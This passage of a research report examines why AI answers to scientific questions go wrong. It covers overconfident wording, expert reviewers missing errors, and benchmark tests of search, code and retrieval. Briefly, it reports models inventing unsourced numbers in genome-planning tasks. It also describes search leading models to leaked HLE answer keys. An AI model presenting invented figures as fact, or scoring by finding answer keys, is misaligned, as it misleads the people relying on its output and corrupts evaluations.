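Epoch's graders were better placed than an ordinary reader to catch errors because they knew the tasks from their own work, had a list of requirements and expected to find faults. They work more on AI and economics than on physics, chemistry or biology.

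### Errors that reviewers let through

Experts can miss faults in ordinary review that other experts find once they have reason to be suspicious. For *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), 22 bioengineering groups wrote 608 test items, including 380 multiple-choice questions. Experts in each group reviewed its items, and a central team then checked the items' quality. After testing models, Ye and colleagues picked 40 multiple-choice questions that the models had nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. They gave these to experts from other groups without telling them which were which. The experts flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal.

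Specialists had already passed all 21 questions. The comparison is imperfect, because questions with extreme results are more likely than most to be faulty, and a question can need revision without having a wrong answer. The specialists were also reviewing questions written by people, not answers from models. But the result suggests that a specialist's approval is less reliable when the specialist has no particular reason to expect a problem. HLE's reviewers likewise passed many chemistry and biology answers that other experts later disputed.

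A careful check also takes far longer than reading. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the central formula in Claude's physics paper was wrong, even though he knew the subject well and was looking for mistakes. A reader who wants only one number from such a paper is unlikely to spend that long.

### How assured wording affects readers

People who can't check an answer tend to judge it by how it sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models are wrong when they use strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is". They asked three models the same MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and had them include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 15% were wrong overall, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The figure was 39% for the larger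 Llama 3.1 model and 49% for the smaller one.

Bilingual participants saw very hard geography questions, each with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Expressions of doubt made people more cautious, but less so in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, so the two effects largely cancelled out and the extra hedging did not make Japanese readers safer.

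Plain answers that express neither certainty nor doubt are more worrying. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on these even more than on emphatic ones, and models seldom express certainty or doubt unless a user asks. Readers therefore place the most trust in a model's usual style, which doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

This experiment isolates the effect of wording by hiding the answer itself. A specialist would normally judge the content as well, so the effect is probably a different size for experts reading about their own field.

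Explanations can mislead readers too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the models' own confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who had read the models' standard explanations. People's confidence was much less well calibrated for every model and type of question. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The models were also overconfident on those questions, but their confidence still contained information about accuracy that readers couldn't get from the explanations. Showing readers the models' confidence should help when it is reasonably accurate, but on research-level questions it often isn't.

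### When advice replaces "I don't know"

Access to an AI model can also stop people from admitting that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

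In one experiment with 310 people, access to the model cut the share of "I don't know" replies from 44% to 3%. The paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%, pools participants from several experiments who had no money at stake. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

The table gives the results of the three largest experiments as shares of all questions. Where money was at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing.

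| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know": no AI → AI | Right: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence rated | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| AI on request, confidence rated | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
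| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the first row, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% of the total. Of that 34-point increase, 16 points came from a drop in "I don't know" responses and 18 from a drop in right answers. So some people must have accepted a wrong answer from the model when they knew the right one or could have worked it out.

When money was at stake, people consulted the model less often and got more questions right, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the second row, people with AI access lost about 6 cents per question on average. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The same is true of the language models that kept answering hard HLE questions despite a large penalty for errors.

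There are good reasons to doubt that experts would behave the same way. Participants who didn't remember the colour of a cartoon turtle had no way to check the model's answer, whereas a physicist can test a formula. Participants had only 10 cents at stake, while a physicist has a reputation to protect. The advice was also almost always wrong by design. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what happens when it is usually right, as it normally is with current models.

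The result is more relevant to experts working outside their specialty. A biologist reading a model's statistical argument may have as little knowledge to check it against as the participants had, and the GPQA non-experts' results show that searching the web may not help.

### Checks that have caught errors

Several kinds of checks have caught errors in the cases described so far. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which can show that a check works but not how often it misses errors.

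The easiest check is usually to test a limiting case, where the reader puts in a value for which the right answer is obvious and sees whether the formula gives it. Setting the noise to zero ruled out the complicated wrong formula for the quantum circuit, and similar tests exposed bugs in Schwartz's project. Passing such a test proves much less than failing one. The more common wrong answer for the circuit, that the result is always perfect, passed two of the three limiting cases.

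An independent derivation can catch that error, even if it covers only part of the problem. For the circuit, the short calculation with two gates is enough because it produces the term that the wrong answer leaves out. It is safer to do the derivation before reading the model's argument closely, because someone who follows the argument line by line may accept its hidden assumption. A derivation from first principles also exposed one of the errors in Schwartz's draft.

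Many claims in biology cannot be checked by redoing algebra, so the reader has to trace them to their sources. Each link in a plausible mechanism needs checking, because evidence for the two ends does little to support the links between them. In the *PertReason* audit, many mechanisms that the expert judged to be supported overall had a link without recorded evidence.

A reader who checks a claim against its source can still miss an error if the source is out of date. The superconductivity panel found citations to unrelated materials, which a reader could catch by opening the cited papers. That check wouldn't expose the claim about s-wave pairing, because the early papers did report evidence for it. To catch that error, the reader would also have to look for later work on the question and know enough to recognise that it had changed the conclusion.

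GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment needed yet another kind of check, because its 22% figure was accurate and had no outside source. Anyone who opened a few of the failed runs would have seen that the models had run out of tokens before they could answer.

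## Whether search and code execution reduce confident errors

Most leading models can search the web and run programs while answering a question. Search gives them facts and sources, including ones that appeared after their training ended. When a model searches a chosen collection instead, researchers call it retrieval. With code execution, the model writes a program, runs it and reads the output, so the program does the arithmetic and algebra that the model might get wrong in prose.

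A model with search and code execution still has to decide what to look up and calculate. If a question asks how fast a reaction goes at 35 °C but leaves out the activation energy, the model can search for a typical value and use code to calculate a rate to twelve digits. That rate looks exact but is still a guess. To avoid the error, the model has to notice that the activation energy is missing.

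### More right answers and more confident errors

A tool can raise a model's accuracy and still increase the number of confident errors. These invented figures show how, for a model that may abstain:

| Per 100 questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 60 |
| Abstained | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong, with low stated confidence | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong, with high stated confidence | 10 | 25 |

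Accuracy rises by 10 points, but wrong answers also rise from 30 to 35 and confident errors from 10 to 25. This could happen if a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, so the model rarely abstains and can cite a source even when it is wrong. Similarly, in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who could consult an AI model almost stopped answering "I don't know".

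Researchers can rule this out only if they record abstentions and confidence as well as accuracy. The figures below for leading models on CritPt and HLE cover only accuracy.

### Code on research-level physics

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on CritPt's unpublished physics problems with and without tools. It succeeded in 4.0% of attempts without tools, about 10% with code, and 11.7% with code and web search. Search added little partly because the physicists had written problems whose answers could not be found online. Tools also made GPT-5 more consistent. Without them, it solved three of the 70 problems in at least four of five runs, compared with six with code and seven with both tools.

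GPT-5 failed to solve the published challenge about error detection in quantum computers in five runs without tools, but solved it four times with code. Gemini 3 Flash went wrong by assuming that any state that passes the checks is right. A program doesn't need that assumption, because it can go through all of the million or so combinations of gate failures, keep the ones that pass the checks, and add up how often the state is right. Code can therefore replace a doubtful argument as well as faulty algebra, provided the problem is small enough to calculate directly.

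GPT-5 solved the same challenge in only two of five runs when it had web search as well as code. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the expert who read GPT-5's work noted that it sometimes searched at length before checking whether the results were relevant, and sometimes ran code where a derivation on paper would have been simpler.

Newer CritPt results don't isolate the effect of tools as well. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave its models tools but also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements, so the scores reflect both changes. Hugging Face's agent system, physics-intern, raised Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4% and reached 31.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without it, Kimi K2.6 had often run out of space before answering, so some of its gain may come from finishing more problems.

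Newer models have raised CritPt scores by more than tools raised GPT-5's. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 35.7% on the original problems, three times GPT-5's score with both tools.

The strongest models have less to gain from tools on some research-level mathematics. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, on 49 problems from ArXivMath. It scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. Each problem was run four times, so the model gave 17 wrong answers without tools and 12 with them.

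### HLE with and without tools

HLE, the exam that Phan and colleagues introduced, includes many questions about obscure facts, so search should help more there than on CritPt. The table shows Anthropic's own test results. In the last column, every answer that wasn't right counts as wrong.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
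| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 10% |

Search and code execution reduced the number of wrong answers by 10% to 20%. Fable 5.1, which was the most accurate without tools, improved the least, perhaps because its training had already covered more of what a search would find.

The real benefit could be smaller or larger than these figures suggest. Copies of HLE have spread online, so search can lead a model to the answer key instead of the evidence. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, these copies may inflate the scores of agents that don't filter their searches, and blocking a single website isn't enough. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview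 had looked it up on such a site.

Wrong answer keys make search look less helpful than it is. If the key contradicts the published literature, as FutureHouse found for many chemistry and biology questions, a model that searches well will find the right answer and be marked wrong.

Comparing scores from different testers can also exaggerate the benefit of tools. Zoom lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% with tools, 19 points above its score without tools on Scale's ranking. But Zhai and colleagues measured 39% for the same model without tools on HLE's text questions, which would put the gain at 14 points.

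Finding information no longer seems to be the main obstacle. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, but only 57.2% on HLE with tools. HLE also requires long calculations and specialist judgement, and errors in its answer key limit the score any model can reach.

The developers' tables give no confidence figures, so they don't show whether tools made the models better calibrated. Tools raised Fable 5.1's accuracy by 4.1 points. If the model was overconfident without tools, and tools raised its average confidence by more than that, it became more overconfident overall even though it made fewer mistakes.

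### Python and impossible designs

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether better calculation helps a model recognise an impossible problem. The problems involved steel beams loaded beyond the point of collapse and turbine disks spun faster than their burst speed. The model had to return several quantities and report the problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". At least one of the quantities has no valid value once the beam or disk has failed, so the model should reject the problem.

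Without Python, Claude Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams and 9 of 18 impossible disks, while Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of the beams and 17 of the disks. Giving the models Python did not detectably change either one's rejection rate. With Python, Opus 5 accepted 28 of the 38 impossible designs, the same number as without it. In 22 of those 28 cases, its program had printed the limit, which was below the load or speed in the question.

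One beam in the study, for example, collapses at about 1.70 times its basic load, and the question specified a load 2.21 times the basic load. A program can calculate the 1.70, but the model still has to compare the two numbers and base its answer on the result.

The models already calculated accurately. When Yang and Wang asked only for the limits, the median error was 0.014% or less for each of the 12 models they tested, far too small to explain why some models accepted beams loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse. Python therefore had little to correct. It might help more with a model that calculates badly. The test also included only 38 impossible designs, so it could have missed a small benefit.

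Changing the question worked much better than adding a tool. On a new set of 40 impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer and a single status. It rejected all 40 when Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, and it didn't wrongly reject any sound designs. Software that uses a model for engineering could ask this question first, although they haven't tested such a system.

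### Retrieval and citations in biology

Retrieval ought to be especially useful for questions about biological pathways, because only experimental evidence can show whether a proposed link is real. In *BIOGEN*, Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Mistral-7B, explain the functions of ten groups of *Salmonella* genes. They measured a "hallucination rate" of 0.10 when the model worked from memory and 0 when it could use papers from PubMed and protein records from UniProt.

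This evidence is weaker than it sounds. There were only ten groups, so a rate of 0.10 means one explanation. The measure also differs from the AA-Omniscience rate of the same name. It counts explanations that don't cite any paper or protein record by its identifier. An explanation passes if it includes one identifier in the right format, whatever the record contains. Nine of the ten explanations the model wrote from memory also passed.

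The retrieved records also matched the claims poorly. Of 372 records, 99.7% never mentioned the gene in question by any of its names, and most were about the organism or a general process. The fall from 0.10 to 0 therefore shows that the explanations had more citations, but not that they were better supported.

It is also unclear whether retrieval caused the fall. In BIOGEN, three automatic critics score each explanation after the model writes it. Hossain and colleagues report a rate of 0 in one test without the critics and 1.00 in another. A rate of 1.00 means that no explanation cited an identifier. Four general-purpose agent systems that used the same model and sources had rates from 0.1 to 1.0, so access to evidence didn't guarantee that a system would cite it.

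BIOGEN's confidence labels show how a system can present weak evidence as strong. BIOGEN labels an explanation "High confidence" based on how its critic score ranks among the explanations in the same run. The ten *Salmonella* explanations had an average critic score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven of them got the label. In a run on *E. coli* genes, the average was 0.35 but all ten explanations got the label, so a reader who saw only the labels would have trusted the weaker set more.

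### How a real source leads to a wrong answer

One BIOGEN explanation links the gene STM2697 to iron uptake and cites two papers. The system added a note that some of the retrieved titles don't contain the genes' names. A reader who looked up such a paper and saw that it was real and covered *Salmonella* and iron might accept the claim, even if the paper never mentions the gene.

Wrong answers with citations often begin with a search that returns text on the right subject but not on the exact point. Because a model predicts each word from the preceding text, the retrieved text makes some claims more likely to appear in the answer, whether or not they apply to the gene, cell type or material being asked about. The model fills in what the source doesn't cover with general knowledge and puts the citation at the end of the sentence, where it seems to support the whole claim.

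A source can also be relevant but out of date, like the early papers on s-wave pairing that AI systems cited in their answers to the superconductivity panel.

Retrieved knowledge can also make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate. In the PertReason audit, retrieved knowledge made Qwen3-4B's explanations more coherent but less well supported.

Search may also weaken one of the better warning signs, disagreement between repeated answers. If the model retrieves the same misleading page on every attempt, it could give the same wrong answer each time.

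### Blocking numbers that have no source

Software can also stop a model from reporting any number that didn't come from a tool. In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built such a system for genome writing, the insertion of new DNA at a chosen place in the genome. They gave three models 40 planning tasks. Each task required six quantities that a model can't know without a calculation, such as a safety score for the site and the number of places where the DNA might be inserted by mistake.

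| Model | Invented: no tools, ordinary prompt | Invented: no tools, told not to invent | Invented: with tools | Quantities resolved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (120 billion parameters) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

With no tools and an ordinary prompt, the models invented nearly every number, and none of them gave a range or marked a number as an estimate. This was partly because the prompt told them to fill in all six quantities. The researchers counted a number as invented if no tool had produced it, so some of these numbers could have been right by luck.

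Telling the models not to invent numbers almost eliminated the problem in all three. Ali and colleagues argue that this isn't a guarantee, since finding no invented numbers among 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and a different model may respond less well to the instruction. That matters for software that has to work with any model. For someone using one of the two larger models, the tools help mainly by supplying numbers where a cautious model would leave a blank.

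The tools helped the smallest model less. It invented nothing but resolved only 27% of the quantities, counting cases in which a tool reported that the value was unknown. The tools could supply numbers for only four of the six quantities. The developers wrote the tasks themselves, and none of the three models was a leading one.

Tools can also return wrong numbers. One of PEN-STACK's tools scores how suitable each site in the genome is for inserting new DNA. It put BMI1, a gene that can drive severe leukaemia, at the 99.9th percentile. A model that repeated this score would have recommended a dangerous site without inventing anything. Ali and colleagues added a list of eight sites with documented harm, and the software now lowers their scores, but the list can't cover dangerous sites that nobody has recorded.

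### Which tool helps with which error

The table applies these results to the kinds of error models make in physics, chemistry and biology, and on flawed questions. Several entries are inferred from how the tools work and have not been tested directly.

| Error | Search | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact wrong, such as the hummingbird's tendons | Helps if a reliable source exists | No help |
| Outdated claim | Helps if the model looks for later work | No help |
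| Slip in arithmetic or algebra | Little help | Helps |
| Invalid step in a new derivation | Little help, because nobody has published the answer | Helps if a program can get the result another way |
| Atom or charge lost in a reaction mechanism | Little help | Helps, by counting |
| Balanced but false mechanism | Helps for a well-studied reaction | Helps only if it compares the energies of the rival routes |
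| Pathway link not shown in this type of cell | Helps if someone has done the experiment | No help |
| Fact missing from the question | May find a typical value, which the model should label as an assumption | No help |
| Contradictory or impossible question | May find the law that the question breaks | Can calculate the conflict, but the model may still answer |
| Correct output, wrong conclusion | Little help | Helps only if the model inspects the cases behind the figure |

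GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI, which included an accurate count of missing answers, is an example of the last row. Code helps most when someone chooses the right check, as Schwartz did when he told Claude which standard tests to run on its physics paper.
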